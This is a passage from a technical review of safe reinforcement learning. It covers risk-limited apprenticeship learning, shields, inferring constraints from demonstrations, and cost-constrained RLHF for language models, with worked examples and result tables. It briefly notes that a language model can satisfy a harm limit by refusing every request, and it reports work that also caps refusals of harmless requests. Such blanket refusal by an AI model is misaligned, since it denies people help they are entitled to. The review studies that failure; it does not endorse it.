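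Zhou and Li stopped their experiments after 50 rounds because the search could take a very large number of rounds in the worst case. With their settings, k can halve at most 17 times before it is within the stopping distance of 0.00001 from its lower bound, and each safe policy that isn't close enough raises that bound.

An agent can satisfy the guarantee and still do its task badly. If the algorithm finds no better policy, it falls back on the starting policy, which on the grid can be to stay in the first cell forever. Matching the expert's feature expectations more closely tightens the bound on how much reward the agent can lose, but a closer policy can still earn less reward than one that is further away.

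### Results on the grid and the control tasks

On the 8 × 8 grid, ordinary apprenticeship learning produced a policy with an 82.6% probability of entering the hazard. The algorithm lowered this to 19.0% with a 20% limit and 4.2% with a 5% limit. The expert's probability was 24.6%, so the method can meet a stricter standard than the demonstrator did. Zhou and Li don't report how often these policies reached the goal, but they do measure performance on the two control tasks.

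In the cart-pole task, a longer run is better, up to 200 steps:

| Limit on unsafe runs | Calculated probability of an unsafe state | Average steps before the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49.1% | 165 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| 25% | 9.3% | 136 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| 15% | 6.9% | 118 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |

Every policy satisfied its limit. The 10% limit shortened the average run from 165 steps to 136, a modest loss for a large gain in safety, while the 5% limit shortened it to 83. The safest policy lets the pole fall, which keeps the cart near the centre.

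Zhou and Li's algorithm finds a safe policy that resembles the expert's, but not necessarily the best one within the limit. Loosening the limit doesn't always improve the results. The policy for the 10% limit also satisfies the 20% limit, and it keeps the pole up longer than the policy the algorithm found for 20%. The policy for the 5% limit used less than a hundredth of the allowed risk, while the best policy for the two-path map used its whole allowance.

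In the mountain-car task, a shorter run is better, and the car fails if it needs more than 66 steps:

| Limit on unsafe runs | Calculated probability of speeding near an edge | Average steps to the top |
|---|---|---|
| none | 69.2% | 54 |
| 60% | 43.4% | 57 |
| 50% | 47.2% | 55 |
| 40% | 29.3% | 61 |
| 30% | 18.9% | 64 |
| 20% | 4.9% | never reached it in time |

With a 50% limit, the car was almost as fast as without one, but it still had nearly an even chance of speeding. With a 20% limit, it failed at its task. The expert had reached the top without speeding in all 2,000 demonstrations, in 40 steps on average, so the task doesn't require a high risk of speeding. The failure was probably caused by the features, the model or the search.

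Zhou and Li calculated the probabilities for both control tasks using transition models they built from sampled data, but they took the step counts from 5,000 runs in the actual simulator. They report only the step counts from those runs. Counting unsafe states too would have tested whether the calculated probabilities held outside the model.

### Two agents on one grid

Zhao's *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022) extended the algorithm to two agents on an 8 × 8 grid. Staying put and moving left or right always succeeded, while moving up or down succeeded half the time. The model checker had to cover all 4,096 combinations of the two agents' positions.

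| | First agent's entry probability | Second agent's entry probability |
|---|---|---|
| without a limit | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| with a limit of 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The limit greatly reduced both probabilities, but they still exceed 0.25. This conflicts with Zhao's theorem that each agent's final policy satisfies the limit, possibly because the figures include earlier policies; Zhao describes them as covering the entire learning process. As they stand, the figures support the claim that the method lowers the risk, but not that it enforces the limit.

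Zhao blames the original failure on the initial reward map, where safe and unsafe cells have only slightly different rewards. If that is right, this is a case of low true contrast, and even an accurate learned reward would lead the agents into danger. A limit would still help because it doesn't depend on the reward.

The experiment provides little evidence about agents that affect each other, because its two agents acted independently. Solving two separate single-agent problems would have taken much less computation. On a 16 × 16 grid, the joint problem has 65,536 states, and the average times for the parts of one round add up to about 1 hour 45 minutes.

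### Labels, a transition model and a safe start

The counterexample-guided algorithm needs three things that ordinary apprenticeship learning doesn't provide. The first is a label for every hazard, since the model checker doesn't check for unlabelled ones. If nobody can supply the labels, the learner has to infer the constraint from what demonstrators avoid.

Labels only partly compensate for poor features. If a hazard has the same features as safe ground, no reward weights can distinguish the two, so the planner may keep producing unsafe policies. The check rejects these policies because it uses the labels rather than the features, and the algorithm returns a safe candidate. The agent stays within the limit but may do its task badly.

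The algorithm also needs an accurate transition model. Suppose the model's chance of slipping on the narrow path is 2% per step when the real chance is 5%. Over five steps, the calculated entry probability is 9.6%, which is within a 10% limit, but the real probability is 22.6%. Larger models also take longer to check. On a 64 × 64 grid with a single agent, one round took Zhou and Li about 57 seconds.

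The last requirement, a safe starting policy, is easy to meet on a grid where the agent can stay put. It is harder to meet for a car already moving at speed, because doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

Recent work on shields, programs that block an agent's unsafe actions as it acts, has relaxed the need for an exact model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and requires the agent to stay within its risk limit even in the worst case. Its shield provably allows every policy that meets this requirement and no others. In its experiments, returns improved as the number of samples grew. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt et al., 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Its shield starts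 out strict and loosens as the agent collects data.

On the two-path map, more data lets the agent skirt the hazard more often. If the agent has taken 100 steps beside the hazard and slipped 5 times, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of slipping runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. At the upper end, skirting would have a 45% chance of at least one entry, so a 10% limit on the entry probability would allow skirting in 22% of runs. After 10,000 steps and 500 slips, the same limit would allow skirting in 41% of runs, close to the 44% that exact knowledge would allow. Collecting this data is risky, though, unless the agent can practise in a simulator.

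### When no entry is acceptable

Some hazards are so severe that any permitted probability of entering them is too high. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object to limits on expected cost because they average the danger at one state over the whole run. A car, for example, has to keep its distance at every moment, not just on average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that using a single Lagrange multiplier for all states often makes an agent too cautious in safe areas and still unsafe in dangerous ones.

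Lin and colleagues split the decision between two controllers. The regular controller picks a direction, and the emergency controller picks a mode that should keep the agent safe even if the regular controller makes the worst possible choice. The emergency controller maximises the long-run rate of survival, which is the factor by which the chance of having stayed safe is multiplied at each step. A factor of 1 means the chance doesn't shrink, but a factor of 0.99 leaves only a 53% chance of staying safe for 64 steps. The regular controller then minimises the average task cost among runs that stay safe.

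Their test grid has 5 × 5 cells, with a start on the left, a goal on the right and three hazards in between. In normal mode, a move goes as intended 70% of the time. In shield mode this falls to 60%, but the agent stays where it is whenever a move would have taken it into a hazard. The safe route takes at least eight moves.

Lin and colleagues trained each method with 100 random seeds and tested the policies for up to 60 decisions. Their method had a violation probability of exactly zero and reached the goal more often than two earlier methods based on Lagrange multipliers, which both had high violation probabilities. All the methods could use shield mode, so the comparison shows that the new method learned to use it more reliably. It doesn't show that the method can find safe behaviour by itself, because shield mode is built to block every entry.

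The guarantee has similar conditions. If some emergency policy can keep every step safe, the policy the algorithm converges to will never enter a hazard. The guarantee doesn't cover exploration during training or a policy from a run that stops early. On Zhou and Li's grid, where 20% of moves are random and no shield blocks them, zero risk may be impossible without giving up the task. A limit such as 5% is then more useful, because it lets the designer decide how much risk to accept for the task.

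### Separate cost models for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice between using a single reward and adding a separate limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits a reward model to people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to produce answers with a high reward. If the same reward covers helpfulness and harmlessness, a very helpful answer can get a high reward despite some harm.

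Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits two models instead. The reward model learns from judgements of which answer is more helpful, and the cost model learns from judgements of which is more harmful. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold, using a Lagrange multiplier as above. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that developers have to train three models, which takes a lot of memory and computation.

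In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that a limit on the average cost can miss rare but severe harm. Suppose one model's answers all have a cost of 1, while another's have a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 100 in the rest. Both have an average cost of 1, so any limit on the average allows either both models or neither.

The method compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. It sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, then adds up the differences at every position where the new model's cost is lower than the reference model's. Training must keep this total above a chosen value.

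The total counts improvements without subtracting the places where the new model is worse. If costs can't be negative and the reference model always has a cost of 1, the second model above scores 0.99 out of a possible 1, although its worst answers are a hundred times as costly as the reference model's. The paper notes that the measure doesn't certify that one distribution is better throughout, and also offers a version that gives more weight to the highest costs. The choice of weights matters a great deal for rare hazards, since the second model would score zero if only the worst 1% counted.

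Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety judgements, and on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. They report that its answers were less harmful than those from Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench, and similarly helpful. This suggests that limiting more than just the average harm can help in practice, but a general improvement in harmlessness doesn't show how well the method prevents the rarest and worst answers.

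A language model can also satisfy a harm limit by refusing every request, much as an agent on a grid can satisfy one by staying in its first cell. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) therefore limits both harmful help and refusals of harmless requests. Both limits apply to rates measured by an automatic scorer. If the scorer recognised only half of the harmful answers, a measured rate of 5% would mean a real rate of 10%, and the multiplier would stop rising too soon.

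Testing the finished model on separate data can detect some failures to meet the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) sets aside part of the data and uses it to calculate an upper bound on the trained model's unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. To confirm a harm rate below 5% with 95% confidence, a tester needs at least 59 independent answers, all of them harmless. But if the same cost model judges those answers, any kind of harm it fails to detect will pass the test too, just as an unlabelled pit passes the model checker.

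## Inferring a constraint from what demonstrators avoid

Even if nobody can label the hazards for a model checker, the demonstrations may show where they are, because people who know about a pit walk round it. Constraint inference is the use of such behaviour to identify states or actions that an unstated rule forbids, usually with the reward assumed to be known.

### A better route that nobody took

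If an expert plans well but passes up a route that would have earned more reward, some rule must forbid at least one step of that route. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) bases a method on this inference. The method generates routes that obey all the known rules and earn more than the demonstrated ones, and treats each of them as unsafe. It then searches for a set of forbidden states such that every unsafe route passes through at least one of them and no demonstration passes through any.

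Suppose the learner on the six-cell grid knows the rewards of ordinary cells and the goal, but assumes the hazard is an ordinary cell. The straight route then seems to be worth 6.2 and the detour 3.12, so an expert who takes the detour appears to give up 3.08 for no benefit. The start and the goal are on both routes, so the hazard is the only cell that can explain the choice.

On a larger map, the evidence is often less specific. If the straight route crosses four cells that the expert never entered, the detour shows that at least one of them is off limits, but not which one. If the expert crosses three of the four while demonstrating another task, the fourth must be the hazard, provided the same rule applies to both tasks.

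The inference doesn't require an estimate of how bad the hazard is, so it doesn't matter that safe runs look the same whether the contrast is 10 or 100. However, it does require the right reward. If people dislike walking through mud and the learner's reward counts only distance, every muddy shortcut they pass up will look forbidden, and more runs won't correct this.

### Choosing the most likely constraint

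Experts sometimes take a worse route for no particular reason, so a single detour doesn't prove that a constraint exists. Scobee and Sastry therefore infer constraints by calculating likelihoods. They start from the maximum-entropy model and add a constraint, which reduces the probability of every path that breaks it to zero and redistributes that probability among the remaining paths.

Suppose that a share m of the paths the model expects would break the constraint. Each remaining path then becomes 1 ÷ (1 − m) times as probable. If N independent demonstrations all obey the constraint, their likelihood grows by a factor of

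(1 − m)^(−N)

On the six-cell grid with β = 1, the model predicts that about 96% of runs go straight through the hazard. Forbidding the hazard makes a single run along the top row about 23 times as likely.

The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. The candidates can be single states, single actions or single features. For a car, a speed limit forbids states and a weak engine rules out some actions. The algorithm works as follows:

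1. Calculate how an agent would behave under the known reward and the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate, calculate the share of runs that would touch it at least once. A run that spends ten steps in a cell counts once.
3. Discard every candidate that a demonstration touches, and pick the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Measure how much closer this constraint brings the model to the demonstrations. If the improvement is above a threshold, add the constraint and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

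The measure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated paths and the paths the model predicts. Adding one constraint reduces it by −ln(1 − m).

Adding constraints one at a time takes far less computation than comparing every combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% of the probability that the best possible pair would remove, and that larger sets remove at least 63% of what the best set of the same size would.

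### Tests on a grid and with people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9 × 9 grid, using 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1. The agent could move diagonally, and the reward favoured short routes. The algorithm identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, but an agent would hardly ever have made that move because the goal was to the right of the start.

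In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square. They learned the reward with maximum-entropy IRL from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. This is a practical way to get a reward when a hazard is new.

The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor but missed some of its cells and marked three harmless cells as forbidden. The missed cells didn't matter for this walk, because the ones it found already made crossing any part of the obstacle unlikely. The missed cells could matter for someone approaching from another side. A lower threshold might have caught them, but it could also have added more false constraints.

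### Small hazards leave little evidence

The likelihood formula shows how much harder it is to find a hazard that few people would have walked through anyway. The table gives the factor by which forbidding a cell raises the likelihood of the demonstrations:

| Share of expected runs that cross the cell | 10 demonstrations | 100 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,024 | over 10³⁰ | over 10³⁰⁰ |
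| 10% | 2.9 | 38,000 | over 10⁴⁵ |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Ten demonstrations are plenty to infer a hazard that half of all runs would otherwise cross, but even a hundred provide very little evidence of one that only 1% would cross. Few runs would cross a pit that occupies one cell in a wide field with dozens of equally good routes past it, so the method could miss the pit even if falling in would be fatal. Constraint inference doesn't require knowing how severe a hazard is, but this form of it still requires the hazard to lie where agents want to go.

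The stopping rule makes this worse. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm adds a cell only if −ln(1 − m) exceeds 0.1, so m must be above 9.5%. The rule measures improvement per demonstration, so adding demonstrations doesn't help. After 1,000 runs, the evidence for a cell with a 1% share is strong, but the algorithm still won't add it. A user who wants to find small hazards should lower the threshold as runs accumulate.

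A single bad run can also make the algorithm miss a constraint completely, because it discards any candidate constraint that a demonstration violates. Zhou and Li's expert entered an unsafe cell in 24.6% of runs. If every run were recorded, a set of ten would have a 94% chance of including at least one that entered an unsafe cell. The failed runs are valuable, but the user has to separate them from the successful ones before using this method.

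Scobee and Sastry suggest a correction for recordings from which someone has already removed the failures, but they didn't test it. If 5% of steps along the edge of a hazard slip into it, 5% of such steps will be missing from the recordings. The corrected model predicts both this gap and the absence of recorded slips.

### Harmless cells that nobody visited

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and forbid safe cells. If it may forbid any combination of states and actions, the likelihood is highest when it forbids everything the demonstrations don't contain. The agent could then do little except repeat recorded moves.

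Scobee and Sastry discuss three ways to prevent this. The designer can supply a list of plausible constraints, penalise large sets of constraints, or stop adding constraints early, as their algorithm does. Early stopping works only if there are enough demonstrations. Suppose a map has 40 harmless cells, each of which 10% of runs would cross. After ten runs, about 14 of them will be unvisited by chance, and all 14 pass the threshold of 0.1. After 50 runs, the expected number is 0.2.

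Lowering the threshold to catch small hazards increases the number of runs required. If each run has a 1% chance of crossing a harmless cell, ten runs have a 90% chance of missing it, and 1,000 runs have a 0.004% chance. In the simulated grid, lower thresholds produced more false constraints, and more demonstrations produced fewer.

Many runs of a single task may still leave most of the map unvisited. An expert who always walks from the front door to the kitchen provides no evidence that the bedroom is safe.

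### Several tasks with one shared constraint

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by combining demonstrations of different tasks. A household robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up, so demonstrations of both tasks provide evidence about the same rule. The method assumes that the reward for each task is known.

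The algorithm alternates between two calculations. For each task, it finds the policy with the highest reward that satisfies the current constraint. It then changes the constraint to heavily penalize places where these policies go and the experts don't. With a single task, this can penalize every place the expert didn't visit, because the policies usually include some random exploration. With many tasks, one expert's route shows that a place is safe even if another expert never went there.

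They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall had a cost of 1. The experts avoided the walls in all ten tasks, which ended at different cells on the right-hand side. The maze map has 100 cells, 64 of them free. The table counts the free cells that each approach mistook for walls:

| How the researchers used the demonstrations | False walls |
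|---|---|
| one network, one task | 15 |
| ten networks, one per task, averaged | 16 |
| ten networks, one per task, counting a wall if any network found one | 33 |
| one network, all ten tasks | 0 |

Training on a single task produced false walls that covered seven of the ten goal cells. Averaging separate networks didn't help, because each had already marked as forbidden the places its own expert had no reason to visit. The network trained on all the tasks also found every real wall. But those walls were easier to find than small hazards would be, because they were three cells thick and stood between the robot and its goals.

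Kim, Swamy and colleagues also ask how many tasks are enough to identify the constraint exactly. They need as many different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must have been able to get more reward without the constraint. An 8 × 8 grid with five actions would require 320 such experts.

They prove a weaker but more practical result for tasks drawn at random. With enough training tasks, the learned policies are almost as safe as the experts on average over new tasks, and the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. But an agent can be safe on average and still miss a small hazard. Suppose a pit is in the way in 1% of tasks. There is a 90% chance that it is in the way in none of ten training tasks, and a 37% chance that it is in the way in none of 100. An agent that misses the pit will still be safe in 99% of new tasks.

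### Demonstrators with unknown rewards

We rarely know what reward a person is pursuing. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer constraints without knowing it, requiring only that the demonstrators are safe. The method, CoCoRL, relies on the fact that any mixture of safe policies is also safe if the constraints limit average costs.

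Suppose a hidden rule allows an average of at most 0.5 steps in a dangerous area. One demonstrator averages 0.2 steps there and another averages 0.4. Any mixture of their policies averages between 0.2 and 0.4 steps, so it obeys the rule even though the learner doesn't know the limit. CoCoRL allows exactly those policies whose feature expectations are a mixture of the demonstrators'. For a new task, it finds the allowed policy with the highest reward.

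Inferring a constraint from what demonstrators avoid works well for a hazard that none of them entered. If each cell has its own feature, every allowed policy must have a total of zero for the hazard's feature, so the agent can't enter the hazard, even if it is far from any high-reward route. But the method also rules out every harmless cell that nobody visited. If the hazard shares its features with safe ground, the method may allow the agent to enter it.

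Kim, Swamy and colleagues object that an agent restricted to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe, so a less cautious learner has to assume more about the constraint or the reward. They also prove that the loss of reward disappears as demonstrations accumulate, if the demonstrators are nearly optimal and new tasks resemble theirs.

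One experiment compared CoCoRL with three versions of IRL on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. Each test used 100 random seeds.

| Test | CoCoRL | IRL methods | Reusing the best demonstrator's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| same grid, same kind of task | safe | unsafe | safe |
| same grid, new goals | safe | unsafe | safe |
| trained with 20% random moves, tested with none | safe | unsafe | unsafe |

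The IRL methods came closest to safe behaviour in the original setting, but they violated many constraints even there, so transfer wasn't the only cause of their failure. One of them was unsafe even though it knew the demonstrators' rewards and had to learn only a shared penalty.

The last column partly supports Kim's objection. When the grid's dynamics stayed the same, CoCoRL did exactly as well as choosing the best existing demonstrator. It did better when the dynamics changed, because it could compute a new policy that satisfied the old limits.

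Lindner and colleagues also simulated a road junction where the demonstrators only turned left or right and the learner had to drive straight on. CoCoRL drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also performed well. When it couldn't find an allowed policy, it stopped before the junction, which was safe but earned nothing. IRL usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward. IRL violated the constraints much more often on the new task, probably because the learned penalty was no longer the right size.

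### Is a separate constraint necessary?

Two theorems from the same paper explain why a learned reward can fail here, and the earlier map with a narrow path and a wide path illustrates both. The first theorem is that in some environments, every reward IRL could return has at least one unsafe optimal policy. On the map, the best policy under a limit of 0.10 expected entries was to take the narrow path 40% of the time. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal also makes it optimal to take the narrow path every time, which exceeds the limit.

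The second theorem is about sharing a penalty between tasks. The paths tie at a penalty of 8 if the wide path earns 2 less, and at 16 if it earns 4 less, so no single penalty can make both experts' policies optimal.

These theorems are most relevant to limits that permit some risk. If a rule bans a hazard completely and moves always succeed, one large penalty can work for many tasks. Kim, Swamy and colleagues also point out that the second theorem doesn't apply to their method, because the method rescales the learned constraint for each task.

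Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that much of the added complexity of constraint inference is unnecessary during learning. Constraint inference normally searches for a cost function c, a multiplier λ and a policy at the same time. But c and λ affect the policy only through their product λc, so instead of finding a cost of 1 in the hazard and a multiplier of 8, a learner could find a cost of 8 directly.

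The multiplier is provably redundant whenever the learner can scale its cost functions up freely. If the rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, constraint inference becomes ordinary IRL with a known task reward. The result doesn't cover cost functions with a fixed range, such as the 0-to-1 classifiers in some earlier methods.

Hugessen and colleagues tested constraint inference on five simulated robots, mostly with constraints on the robots' position. They compared IRL with MECL, a standard method that uses a multiplier, over five random seeds. Their best version of IRL earned significantly more reward before the first violation, and it had significantly fewer episodes with violations on three of the four summary statistics. The results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to learn the policy, so the researchers don't claim that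 IRL is always better.

In further tests, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated runs broke the constraint. Both IRL and MECL still had almost no violations. These methods compare average behaviour, so unlike in Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, an occasional bad run doesn't rule out a constraint.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare adding a correction to the known reward with inferring a separate constraint. Their analysis shows that correcting the reward requires fewer samples, but the corrected reward may fail to keep the agent safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint largely avoids this problem. Their experiments agree with the analysis, and they derive conditions under which a policy based on the transferred constraint is nearly optimal.

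The two papers address different questions, so they are compatible. Hugessen and colleagues show that ordinary IRL can learn the cost function. They recommend transferring it as a constraint, with a new multiplier for each task, although their main experiments don't test this. On the two-path map, for example, a learned cost of 8 per entry would need a multiplier of 2 if the wide path earned 4 less.

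A separate constraint can't correct a mistake about where the danger is. In the earlier example of a hazard behind a doorway, a learner that forbade only the doorway would still let the agent reach the hazard through a second entrance.

### Treating unfamiliar states as risky

Some recent methods don't try to identify the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which adjusts the values an agent assigns to its actions. A neural network estimates the probability p that a state resembles those in the demonstrations. An unfamiliar state gets a penalty of log p, which is −0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 for 0.01. The method also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in a matching demonstrated state.

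They recorded 40 safe human demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks and trained every method with three random seeds. The table compares SafeQIL with ordinary reinforcement learning, which ignores safety, and with VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over constraints. Each entry gives the safety cost, followed by the reward:

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
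|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach a goal | 49 / 27.5 | 63 / 21.9 | 34 / 5.3 | 0 / 11.4 |
| circle within boundaries | 392 / 58.8 | 5 / 26.3 | 29 / 27.1 | 0 / 24.3 |
| press buttons | 299 / 19.5 | 35 / −14.1 | 70 / −3.8 | 0 / 14.1 |
| push an object | 245 / 1.5 | 56 / −9.1 | 57 / −0.6 | 0 / 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. VICRL had a lower average safety cost on three of the four tasks, but it did much worse at pressing buttons and pushing objects. Both methods did far worse than the human demonstrators, who had no safety cost and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three tasks. SafeQIL also has to practise in the environment, where its mistakes have real consequences unless it uses a simulator.

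### Generating the unsafe examples

The newest method, presented in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), again infers a hazard when demonstrators pass up a better route. It uses this inference to create unsafe examples on a computer, so nobody has to enter a hazard. The reward must be known, but the method learns from the demonstrations how the agent moves.

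The method takes a short piece of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions and predicts where they would have led. It then compares the predicted reward with that of the expert's own actions, including an estimate of the reward still to come. If a changed version has a higher predicted reward, the method treats it as unsafe and trains a neural network to give it a high constraint value. The network must also give low values to the demonstrated states, and its values must account for why the expert didn't improve the route further.

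If the expert is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact, any better alternative to the expert's behavior provably breaks the constraint at some step. In practice, if an expert overlooks a shortcut, the shortcut will look forbidden.

On four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe areas, which is the area in both divided by the area in either. Their method scored 0.707 on average, while ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from possibly unsafe runs, scored 0.425. A planner using the learned constraints spent 4% to 9% of its steps in unsafe areas, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Some of the remaining violations came from the planner, which cut across corners in three mazes even when given the true constraint.

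The overlap score would be a poor measure for a small hazard because, for every method, the researchers marked the 15% of positions with the highest constraint values as unsafe. If the hazard covered 1% of the map, even a perfect ranking would score 0.07.

On five simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues reduced average violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps, and its average reward rose slightly. Much less data can be enough if the designer knows the form of the constraint. A related version of the method estimated one robot's position limit as −2.98 from a single demonstration, when the true limit was −3. For another robot with the same limit, it estimated −2.05, probably because the demonstration was further from optimal.

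The generated examples stay close to the demonstrated routes, and the method keeps only those that earn more reward than the expert did. If all the demonstrations on the six-cell grid run along the top row, from one corner to the other, stepping down into the bottom row only lengthens the route. No altered route that enters the hazard earns more than the expert's, so the method gets no unsafe examples from these demonstrations.
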